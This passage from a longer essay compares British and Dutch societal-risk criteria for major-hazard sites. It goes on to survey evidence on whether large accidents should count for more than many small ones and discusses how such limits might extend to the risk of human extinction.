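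In 2001 HSE kept the frequency of 1 in 5,000 but lowered the number of deaths from 500 to 50, which made the criterion ten times stricter. *Recommendations on land use* gives two reasons. The Canvey figure covered a complex of ten major installations, whereas the new criterion was for one, and technology had improved since the Canvey studies. The first reason accounts for the whole change, with no allowance for better technology. A single site on the new line has F(N) = 0.01/N, and ten such sites together have 0.1/N, which is the Canvey line.

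A "single major industrial activity" means everything one company controls at one location, such as all the manufacturing and storage units inside its fence. It can also mean a whole cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Three neighbouring plants with separate owners therefore get three allowances, but they get only one if a single company runs them as one site.

HSE said its figure applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It meant the figure particularly for hazards that people have some choice about accepting, such as a chemical works that continues to operate next to a housing estate. Applying the figure to AI therefore goes beyond the use HSE intended.

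One point does not make a line. HSE's later guidance for chemical sites assumed a slope of 1, which turns 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 into

F(N) = 50 × (1/5,000) / N = 0.01/N

The HSE guidance put the boundary of the broadly acceptable band 100 times lower, at 0.0001/N, whereas the transport committee had used a factor of 1,000. These lines have less authority than the point they run through. UKOPA (2007), the association of British pipeline operators, recorded a meeting at which HSE had still declared no formal policy on F-N curves beyond the single point. The lines came only from its hazardous installations directorate.

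The same guidance said inspectors should preferably judge a site by its expected deaths, partly because research had raised doubts about giving large accidents extra weight. It gave boundary values of 75,000 and 520 without stating a unit. The unit must be a millionth of a death per year, because the upper line permits 0.075 expected deaths per year if it stops at 1,000 deaths, and the lower line permits 0.00052 if it stops at 100. These cutoffs also explain why the lines on British graphs sometimes drop vertically at 100 and 1,000 deaths. HSE told the pipeline operators that these drops were only artefacts of the calculation, so they don't mean that larger accidents are forbidden.

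### A British limit that inspectors did not enforce

Between 2001 and 2004 HSE estimated the societal risk around every major-hazard site in the country. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion. HSE's 2007 consultation listed 54 such sites, and UKOPA's *Societal risk seminar* (2009) gives about 55.

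A site above the societal line faced far weaker demands than one that broke a limit on individual risk. The HSE guidance, since withdrawn, told inspectors that current policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It said operators should make cheap improvements voluntarily and might make larger ones when old equipment reached the end of its life. The guidance also renamed the top band "uncomfortably high". Stanley and colleagues think the policy of not enforcing reductions probably explains the new name.

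No law sets the criterion, but a company that uses its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict, as Stanley and colleagues point out. Societal risk also affects the ALARP test. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on what operators of chemical sites must submit, says that a judgement of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. An operator may therefore have to pay for a precaution against a disaster even if it could refuse to pay as much to prevent the same number of deaths occurring one at a time.

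The lack of a working societal limit matters most in planning. When a builder proposes houses near a chemical site, HSE considers how many people would live in them and how vulnerable they would be, but it does not count the people who already live nearby. A town could therefore add one estate after another, each acceptable by itself, while the death toll from the worst accident kept growing. In 1992, after assessing more than 5,000 proposals in 15 years, HSE recognised that each development added very little to the national risk, but that together they would eventually add a significant amount if left uncontrolled.

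The government consulted on a remedy in 2007, and most respondents wanted societal risk to count in planning and in on-site safety measures. O'Donnell described trials in three planning areas containing seven hazardous sites, and HSE hoped to put the results into practice in 2010 or 2011. Yet in 2018 Stanley and colleagues found there was still no agreement to use local societal risk in planning decisions. The chemical industry had worried that strict criteria would put British firms at a disadvantage abroad.

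### The Dutch line and its loss of status

Dutch regulators call societal risk "group risk" and count only accidents that kill ten or more people. In *Omgaan met risico's*, a policy paper that accompanied the 1989 national environmental plan, the government set a maximum frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year for such accidents at a single establishment. For higher death tolls the limit falls with a slope of 2 on a log-log plot, so the maximum frequency of accidents that kill N or more people is 0.001/N² per year.

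At first this was a strict limit that no part of a site's F-N curve could cross. *Recommendations on land use* records that this caused problems, so the government turned the limit into an "orientation value". An authority could then approve a plan that exceeded the line if it consulted the fire service and others and recorded its reasons. The 2004 decree gave a council no discretion over a new house where the location-specific risk was two in a million per year, but the council could approve a plan that put the group risk at ten times the orientation value if it explained why.

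The line was awkward to use even as a guide. Experts disagreed about the calculations, so the government made everyone use the same software. Many officials and residents found group risk hard to understand, partly because it is a curve that cannot be drawn as a contour on a map. Consultants tried to solve this with maps that showed places where group risk was already high in orange and places with room for more building in green.

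The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, went further. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, explains that authorities still test plans against location-specific risk, but that "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic gas replace group risk. An attention area is the zone around a site where people inside buildings may not be sufficiently protected in an accident without extra measures. The idea came from the two chambers of the Dutch parliament, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), and is meant to let local authorities weigh safety openly at the start of a plan. Authorities can draw an attention area on a map, unlike an F-N curve, but its size does not depend on how many people live inside it.

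Dutch law still covers group risk, but national rules no longer prescribe a calculated curve. RIVM (2026), the Dutch public health institute, quotes an article of the government's decree on the quality of the living environment under which municipal plans must take account of the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

Some provinces still use the old line. The rules in South Holland, which includes the port of Rotterdam, define an orientation value against which authorities compare group risk (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2023). Where a site already exceeds that value, the province's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) calls for figures showing that safety measures work. The aim is to stop group risk from rising sharply, and preferably to hold it level or reduce it. Under municipal rules in Gemeenteblad (2026), how much explanation a council must give also depends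 partly on whether the risk is likely to be below the orientation value. The Dutch line therefore remains in use as a provincial benchmark, but it is no longer quite accurate to call it the national criterion.

### How far apart the lines are

The table shows the highest yearly frequency that each line allows for one site.

| Deaths (N or more) | British upper line, 0.01/N | British broadly acceptable line, 0.0001/N | Dutch orientation value, 0.001/N² | British upper line divided by Dutch |
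|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

The Dutch line meets the British broadly acceptable line at 10 deaths and is lower above that number. A site's societal risk could therefore be low enough that HSE would ask for almost nothing more, yet still exceed the Dutch value. The invented chemical plant with five possible accidents stayed under 0.01/N throughout, but its frequency is 59 times the Dutch value at 10 deaths and 400 times at 200.

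The gap in expected deaths is smaller than the last row suggests, because the largest accidents contribute only part of the total. For accidents with 10 to 1,000 deaths, a site whose curve followed the British upper line would have about 0.056 expected deaths per year, while one that followed the Dutch line would have about 0.0002, nearly 300 times fewer. The practical gap is smaller still, since British inspectors did not enforce their line and Dutch councils could exceed theirs.

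Guidance from the government of Flanders (Vlaamse overheid) uses the Dutch formula, but only as optional support for an authority's reasoning when a development would add more than 1,000 people. Hong Kong's upper line is 0.001/N, ten times stricter than the British one, and its guidelines treat any accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable at every frequency. Flamberg and colleagues (2016) and Ehrhart and colleagues (2020) compared national criteria and found that they vary widely, with Switzerland at the strict end and Britain at the lenient end. The Canvey case suggests that each country's figure depends a lot on the plants it already had when someone first calculated their risks. If the figures measured how much risk people can bear, rich countries with similar industries would presumably have chosen more similar ones.

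Neither country applies these lines to floods. The specification for the Thames Barrier required the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000. HSE treated that as roughly the highest chance of a major disaster that a society will tolerate when it has little choice but to face the risk. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum flood probability for each stretch of dike, so that nobody behind the dikes should have a yearly risk of drowning above 1 in 100,000. The standard is stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great damage.

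The individual limit for floods is ten times looser than the one for chemical plants, and the gap in societal risk can be much larger. A dike expected to fail once in 10,000 years and kill 1,000 people would be 100,000 times above the Dutch line for a chemical plant. The Dutch could hardly meet that line for floods without abandoning much of the country, but they can usually move a chemical plant or do without it.

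### One site or the whole country

Neither line limits the national total, and the per-plant limits for reactors don't either. If all 1,400 British sites were exactly at HSE's limit, accidents with 50 or more deaths would happen 1,400 × 1/5,000 = 0.28 times per year, or about once every three and a half years. Accidents with 100 or more deaths would happen 0.14 times per year, which is more than half of HSE's worldwide figure of 0.25 for chemical accidents of that size.

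Nobody expected that to happen, because most sites are well below the line. But by HSE's estimates, the 50 or so sites above it would alone have at least one such accident per century on average (50 × 1/5,000 per year). Those estimates were cautious, because HSE had to assume that each site held all the dangerous material it was allowed to store.

The transport committee ran into the same difficulty. Its Canvey line was for one locality, but it also had estimates for road and rail traffic across the whole country. It therefore calculated a "national scrutiny level" by multiplying the risk per tonne of dangerous cargo at Canvey by the tonnage that Britain handled. If Britain handled 20 times as much as Canvey, the national level would be 20 times as high as the local line. A national risk near that level called for special study. HSE reports that the committee could not decide whether a risk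 at that level was also intolerable. A weakness of using the level as a limit is that the permitted risk grows with the trade.

In 1988 HSE set a limit for an entire industry, judging that one considerable accident per 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. With 20 reactors, the limit for each would be 1 in 200,000 per year. In the 1992 edition HSE went back to a limit for each plant, because it did not know how risky future designs would be and because the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time, perhaps on proposals from competing companies. HSE still thought there must be a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but it could not work out that number from estimates of risk alone.

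The Delft engineer Han Vrijling and colleagues proposed starting from the national total and dividing it among the sites. Their rule takes the average number of deaths per year in the whole country, adds k times the standard deviation (a measure of how much the yearly toll varies), and limits the sum to 100β deaths. The factor β depends on how voluntary the risk is, from 0.01 for a risk imposed on people who get no benefit to 100 for activities like mountaineering.

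Suppose there are S similar sites, and each has a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. The average toll is then S × p × N, which is small for rare disasters, and the standard deviation is about N × √(S × p). Leaving out the average, the rule becomes

k × N × √(S × p) ≤ 100β, so p ≤ (100β/k)² / (S × N²)

The slope of 2 comes from the standard deviation. With k = 3 and β = 0.03, the term in brackets is exactly 1, and each site's limit is 1/(S × N²). For a thousand sites this is 0.001/N², the same as the Dutch line. Together, the thousand sites would be allowed one accident with 100 deaths every 10,000 years, and this national limit would be the same for any number of sites.

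The drawback is that each site's allowance depends on all the other sites. If the number of sites doubled, every existing site would have to halve its accident frequency to offset the risk from the new ones, even if the site itself had not changed.

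## Whether one large accident should count for more than many small ones

The Dutch line is steeper than the British one, so it is stricter on large accidents relative to small ones. The difference reflects a value judgment about whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and if so, by how much.

A common method is to count an accident that kills N people as N^α separate deaths. If α is 1, one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. If α is 2, the large accident counts as a million separate deaths, which makes it 1,000 times as bad as the small accidents combined. If α is below 1, the small accidents are worse in total. For a site with only one possible accident, α has the same effect as the slope a of a criterion line.

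Regulators choose between risks, so the comparison also needs probabilities. The economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, hold expected deaths fixed and ask which spread of possible death tolls people prefer. For example, one certain death and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths both come to one expected death. Someone who prefers the certain death is scale averse, while preferring the gamble is the opposite attitude and corresponds to an α below 1.

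### Three reasons that often run together

Some people think each death is worse when it happens alongside many others. Others argue that a large accident can do further harm by destroying institutions, starting a panic or forcing a government to shut an industry. Still others think regulators should defer to the public, and so should give disasters more weight if people dread them more than the same number of ordinary deaths.

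These reasons need different evidence. Whether a death counts for more when others die in the same accident is a moral question, and the answer would be the same if nobody ever heard of the accident. Whether a large accident causes further harm is a factual question, and analysts can try to estimate that harm and add it to the deaths. The case for deferring to people's dread of large accidents depends partly on what people want, and researchers can ask them.

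The moral claim is the hardest to defend. If α is 2, the thousandth death in an accident adds 1,000² − 999², or 1,999, to the accident's weighted harm. Saving one person from an accident that would otherwise kill 1,000 would be worth 1,999 times as much as saving the only victim of a car crash, though both people stand to lose the same thing.

### Ruin, variation and the Dutch slope

The argument from further harm is much stronger. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson imagines a remote village whose only two doctors are in danger. A coin toss can decide either which of them dies or whether both die or neither does. Each doctor has a 50% chance of dying either way, and the expected number of deaths is one, but only the first option guarantees that the village keeps a doctor. The American president and vice president travel separately for a similar reason.

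The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich discuss, applied this reasoning to a whole country. He compared a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, about two-thirds of the American population at the time. The expected deaths are equal, but Sunstein would give priority to the second risk because he thought losing 200 million people would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200.

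Another possible justification for the Dutch slope of 2 is a dislike of variation in the yearly death toll. Vrijling's rule penalises this variation. Suppose one country averages 1,000 fatal accidents a year, each killing one person, and another averages one accident a year, which kills 1,000. Both average 1,000 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 32 in the first country and 1,000 in the second. With k = 3, Vrijling's rule scores the first country at about 1,095 and the second at 4,000, nearly four times as bad.

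Hospitals and insurers can plan more easily for a steady number of deaths each year, so variation can do harm. But analysts could estimate that harm directly. A regulator who objects to variation itself has to explain why the years without any deaths don't make up for the bad ones.

### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

Scale aversion also conflicts with sharing risk fairly, as Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk*. Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob again. Under the first policy, Ann certainly dies and Bob is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies have one expected death, and most people would probably call the second fairer. But it has a 25% chance that both die, which cannot happen under the first.

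If an accident with N deaths counts as N^α, the unfair policy scores 1. The fair one scores

¼ × 2^α + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0

which is lower than 1 only if 2^α is less than 2, so α has to be below 1. Anyone who prefers the fair policy, and who judges policies only by how many people die, therefore can't be scale averse.

The second condition matters because a regulator can care about who bears a risk as well as how many people die, as HSE does when it sets limits on the risk to individuals. Such a regulator could, without contradiction, want risk to be shared fairly and large accidents to be rarer, but would have to decide how much fairness to give up to make them rarer.

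The conflict is also milder than the word "catastrophe" suggests, because Keeney's result assumes that people's risks are independent. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the chance that ten or more die is only about 1 in 9 million. Sharing such risks fairly does little to make disasters like a burst chlorine tank more likely, where one cloud of gas reaches all the neighbours at once.

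### Accidents as signals

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff objected to choosing any exponent. They drew on several empirical studies to argue that no function of the number of deaths adequately models an accident's impact on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The licensing system that followed the four deaths at Lyme Bay fits their argument, since Britain reacted far less to road accidents, which killed more than 3,000 people a year.

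Treating an accident as a signal about future risk can be rational. Suppose an industry runs 100 plants of a new type. Experts are 90% sure that each plant has a serious accident once in 100,000 years, but think there is a 10% chance that it is once in 100 years. If any plant has a serious accident in the first year, the probability of the worse figure rises to about 99%, whether the accident killed one person or 500.

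A model that counts only deaths, whatever its exponent, leaves out what an accident reveals about the risk. A crash with a familiar cause may kill many people and reveal very little, whereas a near miss in a poorly understood system may show that every risk estimate was too low. On this argument, large accidents can still warrant extra concern, but how much should depend on what they reveal.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

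In 1975 the NRC wrote that the public seemed to accept much greater harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. British Rail acted on a similar belief in 1994. It decided to value preventing a death at £715,330 where passengers or workers had substantial control, as in an accident to one person on a platform, and at £2 million where an accident could affect many people with little control (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*). The higher figure came from the judgement of experienced decision-makers, not from passengers.

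After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground wanted to know whether to spend more on preventing disasters. In early 1994, researchers questioned passengers for the company in 30 focus groups. Of 222 people, 67% disagreed that 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 20% agreed. When offered two schemes that would prevent equal numbers of deaths over 25 years, 46% preferred preventing small accidents, 23% preferred preventing large ones, and 31% thought the schemes equally good.

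The researchers also asked how many deaths each scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. They first calculated that people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later decided that averaging the ratios was misleading, because if half the public values one kind of death twice as highly as the other, and half does the reverse, the average ratio is 1.25 whichever kind of death comes first in the ratio. A corrected method gave 0.79 instead of 0.98.

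The result doesn't quite isolate the value of a life, because some participants doubted that spending could prevent large accidents when their causes are so unusual. Still, it doesn't support a premium for lives lost in large accidents. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) found that people valued Underground safety above road safety because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, not because of large accidents.

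Opinion about large rail accidents barely changed after one happened. In a 1998 study of 130 people, 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. When researchers repeated the study with 150 people from the London commuter area, 23% held this view. In 2003, the rail industry stopped placing a higher value on preventing deaths in large accidents.

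Larger surveys followed in 2006, with 1,033 face-to-face interviews and 1,957 people online. In the pooled results, respondents valued preventing a death in a large collision at 1.18 times the baseline, which was a death in a train accident that killed one passenger. For a death in a tunnel fire, the figure was 1.11 times. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) reported in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* that the premium for accidents with several deaths was not statistically significant. Even if the premium were real, 18% for an accident with ten deaths would correspond to an α of only 1.07. An α of 2 would make each of those deaths count ten times as much as a death in a single-death accident. Blame had a bigger effect than scale, since respondents valued preventing the death of a drunk passenger who fell from a platform at only a third of the baseline.

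Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving 1 to 100 deaths. Neither group was scale averse, meaning that neither judged one large accident to be worse than several small ones with the same total deaths. In one task, participants chose between road-safety options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died in each. The estimated exponent on the number of deaths, α, was 0.84, which makes an accident with six deaths about as bad as 4.5 separate deaths. Some participants explained that they held the authorities responsible for repeated small accidents but saw a rare large one as more like chance.

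People do still feel dread. In *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007) asked 78 people to compare causes of death, first with only the size of each risk shown and then with the causes named. Participants dreaded murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places. But people are much less likely to die in a train accident than in a car, and the lower risk roughly cancelled the effect of the dread. The researchers recommended the same value for preventing a death from every cause they studied. One of them, Michael Spackman, added that people might care about the scale of accidents as citizens even if it matters little to them when considering their own safety.

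Some experiments have found that people are averse to large accidents, but the results are mixed. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether it was better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain or to expose all 100 to independent risks of 1 in 100. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain loss, which is the scale-averse answer because it rules out multiple deaths. In a later replication, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. In a French study, 22 senior officials were strongly scale averse, perhaps because they were responsible for local safety and would have to answer for a disaster. In Sweden, about 40% of public administrators preferred to prevent large accidents and about 40% preferred to prevent small ones, while the general public leaned towards preventing small ones.

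Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from such studies. Thirteen go against scale aversion, three support it and three are mixed. All the choices were hypothetical, and the wording can reverse the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to an imagined disease that threatened 600 people. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose a gamble over a certain loss of 400 lives. When it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option.

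These studies are good evidence against the belief that the public wants deaths in disasters to count for much more than deaths in small accidents. Their results depend too much on how the questions were worded to show whether α should be 0.9, 1 or 1.1.

### HSE gives up its scale-averse index

HSE's inspectors had used an index called a risk integral to roughly estimate the societal risk at chemical sites. It multiplied the frequency of each accident by the number of deaths raised to a power above 1, and added the results. The boundary values in HSE's guidance fit a power of about 1.4. With that power, a site whose curve followed the British line of 0.01/N up to 1,000 deaths would score about 520,000 millionths, close to HSE's boundary of roughly 500,000 millionths.

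The guidance switched to expected deaths after research questioned scale aversion, and this changes which sites look worst. A site that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years has the same expected deaths as one that kills one person per century, but it scores 6.3 times as high when the number of deaths is raised to the power of 1.4.

HSE continued to treat disasters as special. It kept its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, and inspectors' tools still calculated the old index alongside expected deaths. HSE also distinguished societal risk from "societal concern", which includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. Inspectors could therefore use their judgement to account for public reaction, without having to build it into an exponent.

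### The loss of a whole village

Suppose a burst tank kills all 1,000 inhabitants of a village. Is that worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents all over the country?

An accident that kills all 1,000 people in a village also ends its school and customs, because no one is left to carry them on, whereas 1,000 deaths scattered across many towns leave every town working. A strictly neutral count of deaths omits the village's additional loss.

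Grief is a reason to count the large accident for less. If each victim of the scattered accidents leaves five close relatives, 5,000 people are bereaved. In the village, most of the victims' close relatives die too, so fewer people are bereaved. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person has the same chance of surviving however the family divides up. A scale-averse regulator would have to split them up, but Schelling thought they should fly together, because that nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

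If the village has 2,000 inhabitants and the accident kills half of them, the survivors have to cope with both grief and ruin, which may well be the worst case. If the 1,000 victims are instead stadium spectators from a city of a million, the city will carry on. All these accidents sit at the same point on an F-N graph. Wanting to protect communities from ruin is therefore a reason to limit the share of a community that one accident can kill, which a steeper slope doesn't do.

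The size of the premium also matters. With α at 2, losing the village would be as bad as a million scattered deaths, so a government should let 999,999 people die in separate accidents to save it. Few people who think losing a whole village is worse than the same number of scattered deaths would accept that. Counting the loss as equal to 1,200 scattered deaths is much easier to defend, and corresponds to an α of about 1.03.

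### What slope the evidence supports

For accidents with tens or hundreds of deaths, a slope of about 1 fits the evidence best if analysts estimate further harms separately. This conclusion does not extend to larger accidents. The table shows how many separate deaths one accident would equal under different exponents.

| α | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (Rheinberger, road accidents) | 48 | 331 | 110,000 |
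| 1 (neutral) | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1.07 (2006 rail surveys, at face value) | 138 | 1,620 | 2.6 million |
| 1.4 (HSE's former index) | 631 | 15,800 | 251 million |
| 2 (slope of the Dutch line) | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The exponents from the two surveys give weights that differ by less than a factor of two for an accident with ten deaths, but by a factor of 24 for one with a million. An α of 2 gives absurd results well below a million deaths, because any accident that killed more than about 91,000 people would count as worse than all 8.2 billion people alive dying in separate accidents.

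Few studies have examined such large death tolls, and their results conflict. A study of nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths found scale aversion. In another, on saving lives when 5,000 to 20,000 were at stake, participants became less sensitive to each life as the total grew, which the researchers called psychophysical numbing. Sunstein found little extra concern even when the toll reached 200 million, and worried that people neglect risks of this kind.

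If people cannot grasp the difference between 200,000 deaths and 200 million, their answers are a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Whether a million deaths do more than 1,000 times the harm of a thousand depends largely on whether hospitals, food supplies and governments keep working and people outside the disaster can still help, which researchers cannot learn by asking people about train crashes.

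## Whether extinction needs a far stricter limit

Neither HSE nor the Dutch government has set a limit for an event that kills everyone. Extending their existing limits to such an event gives answers ranging from 1 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 10^22 per year. Most of that spread comes from extrapolating F-N lines for chemical works far beyond the accidents that regulators had in mind. Even so, one in a million per year is hard to defend as a limit for extinction, because it would permit 8,200 expected deaths per year. How much stricter the limit should be depends mainly on whether we count people who would never be born, and on how much good the risky technology could do.

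### Extending the existing limits to 8.2 billion deaths

Limits on individual risk apply unchanged to extinction, because each person's chance of dying in an event that kills everyone equals the chance that it happens. A limit of one in a million per year for each person therefore allows a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year. The looser British limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, would allow about a 1% chance of extinction per century.

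The criterion lines depend on the number of deaths, so N becomes 8.2 billion:

British upper line: 0.01/8,200,000,000 = 1.2 × 10^−12, or one in 820 billion per year

Dutch line: 0.001/(8,200,000,000)² = 1.5 × 10^−23 per year

Another approach is to copy the American reactor goals, which limit the added risk to 0.1% of a background risk. For extinction, the matching background is the natural risk from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts that risk below about 6.9 in 100,000 per year, and 0.1% of that bound is about 7 in 100 million per year.

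The limits in the table are illustrations, and the regulators behind the original figures did not propose them.

| Starting point | Highest yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| One in a million for each person | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| 0.1% of the bound on natural extinction | 7 in 100 million | 570 |
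| British upper line | 1.2 in 10^12 | 0.01 |
| British broadly acceptable line | 1.2 in 10^14 | 0.0001 |
| Dutch line | 1.5 in 10^23 | 1.2 in 10^13 |

One in a million is nearly 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the Dutch figure. The limit on individual risk does not depend on the number of deaths, whereas the British line divides by that number and the Dutch line divides by its square. Each extra division makes the limit ten times stricter for an accident with ten deaths, but 8.2 billion times stricter for one with 8.2 billion deaths. The limit for extinction therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of slope.

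Nobody chose those slopes with extinction in mind. HSE anchored its criterion at 50 deaths, and the world's population of 8.2 billion is 164 million times as many. Over that range, changing the slope from 1 to 1.1 makes the limit 6.6 times stricter, and surveys of public attitudes can't distinguish the two slopes. The Dutch slope of 2 is even harder to justify for extinction. One rationale is that people dislike a death toll that varies from year to year, which makes little sense for an event that would leave no later death tolls to compare.

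A slope of 1 means that an activity whose only possible accident is extinction is allowed the same expected deaths as a chemical works that kills one person per century. But a technology that the whole world uses should arguably get a larger allowance than one chemical works. Britain had about 1,400 major-hazard sites for some 60 million people. At that density, the world would have about 190,000 sites, and their combined allowance would permit a technology an extinction risk of about 2 in 10 million per year. Changing what counts as one activity therefore moves the limit by a factor of about 190,000 without changing the slope.

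### The natural rate of extinction as a yardstick

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated limits on the natural risk of extinction from how long humans have already survived, because adding up the probabilities of known hazards might leave some out. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the risk is probably below that as well. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable bound to 1 in 870,000.

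Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might just be luck. To check this, the team tested several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction had been very likely each year, the few species to develop science would mostly have done so early and have a short history behind them. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which the team thought implausible. It also doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or other risks that early humans did not face.

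The result undermines the usual case for a limit of one in a million per year, which is that it adds only one part in ten thousand to a person's ordinary risk of dying. Humanity's natural extinction risk is probably no more than about 1.2 in a million per year, so an extra one in a million could nearly double it, or increase it by an even larger factor if the natural risk is lower. Adding only one part in ten thousand to the species' risk would require a limit of about one in 10 billion per year.

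Background risk is still a questionable guide to what people may impose on each other. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discussed the "asteroid test", under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is below the risk from large asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent objected that one unavoidable danger does not normally excuse adding an avoidable one. Nearly everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but that would hardly justify an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so the asteroid risk may itself be partly avoidable.

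### Four reasons for a stricter limit

If a limit on extinction risk proved too loose and extinction followed, nobody would be left to correct it. Safety regulation depends on people surviving accidents and changing the rules. The airliner standard started from a record of crashes, and Britain licensed adventure centres after the deaths at Lyme Bay.

This reason is weaker where engineers can learn from smaller failures before a large one happens. It also applies to some disasters short of extinction, because a few thousand scattered survivors would not revise safety rules. Those disasters may be much more likely than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

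The loss of future generations could justify a far larger difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because civilisation has existed for only a few thousand years and could continue for a very long time. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% was bigger.

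Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, which today would leave 82 million alive. F-N lines cannot reflect this difference. The extended British line would make the limit for killing everyone only 1% stricter than the limit for killing 99%, and the Dutch line would make it 2% stricter. A regulator who agreed with Parfit would need a separate, much stricter limit for extinction, which would appear as a sharp drop at the end of the line.

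Kent roughly estimated how large the drop might be. If ten billion people are alive at a time, each living 100 years, then 10^17 people would live over the billion years that Earth may remain habitable. That is 10 million times the number alive at any one time, so counting future lives equally would make the limit 10 million times stricter.

The estimate assumes that nothing else ends humanity first. If other extinction risks totalled 1 in 14,000 per year, the expected future would last 14,000 years rather than a billion, and would contain only about 140 times as many lives as the present. At a total of 1 in 1,000 per year, it would contain ten times as many. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it, using a related economic model in which both individual mortality and extinction risk are reasons to discount the future.

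Some philosophers reject the premise that the loss of future lives makes extinction far worse than other catastrophes. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Killing everyone is then worse than killing 99% of people mostly because 82 million more people die. Kent conceded this difficulty when he asked who would be harmed by the loss of future lives. He cited British radiation guidance that gives future people at least as much protection as present ones, but that guidance supports protecting people who will exist anyway, not ensuring that they exist.

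Parfit also described an awkward consequence of person-affecting views. A policy that used up the world's resources would change who met whom and which children were born. People living in poverty two centuries later would not have existed without it, so on the strictest version of these views, the policy would not have harmed them.

Rejecting the premise does not make one in a million a reasonable limit, because the 8,200 expected deaths per year it permits are all deaths of people alive today. The extended British line also counts only deaths of people alive today.

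A third reason for a stricter limit is that extinction would leave nobody outside the disaster to help. When a refinery burns, fire crews and doctors come from places the fire did not reach. Growiec and Prettner (2025) add an evolutionary reason in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A population can have children to replace people who die separately, but it can't recover from an event that kills everyone at once, so humanity may have good reason to accept less risk than its members accept for themselves.

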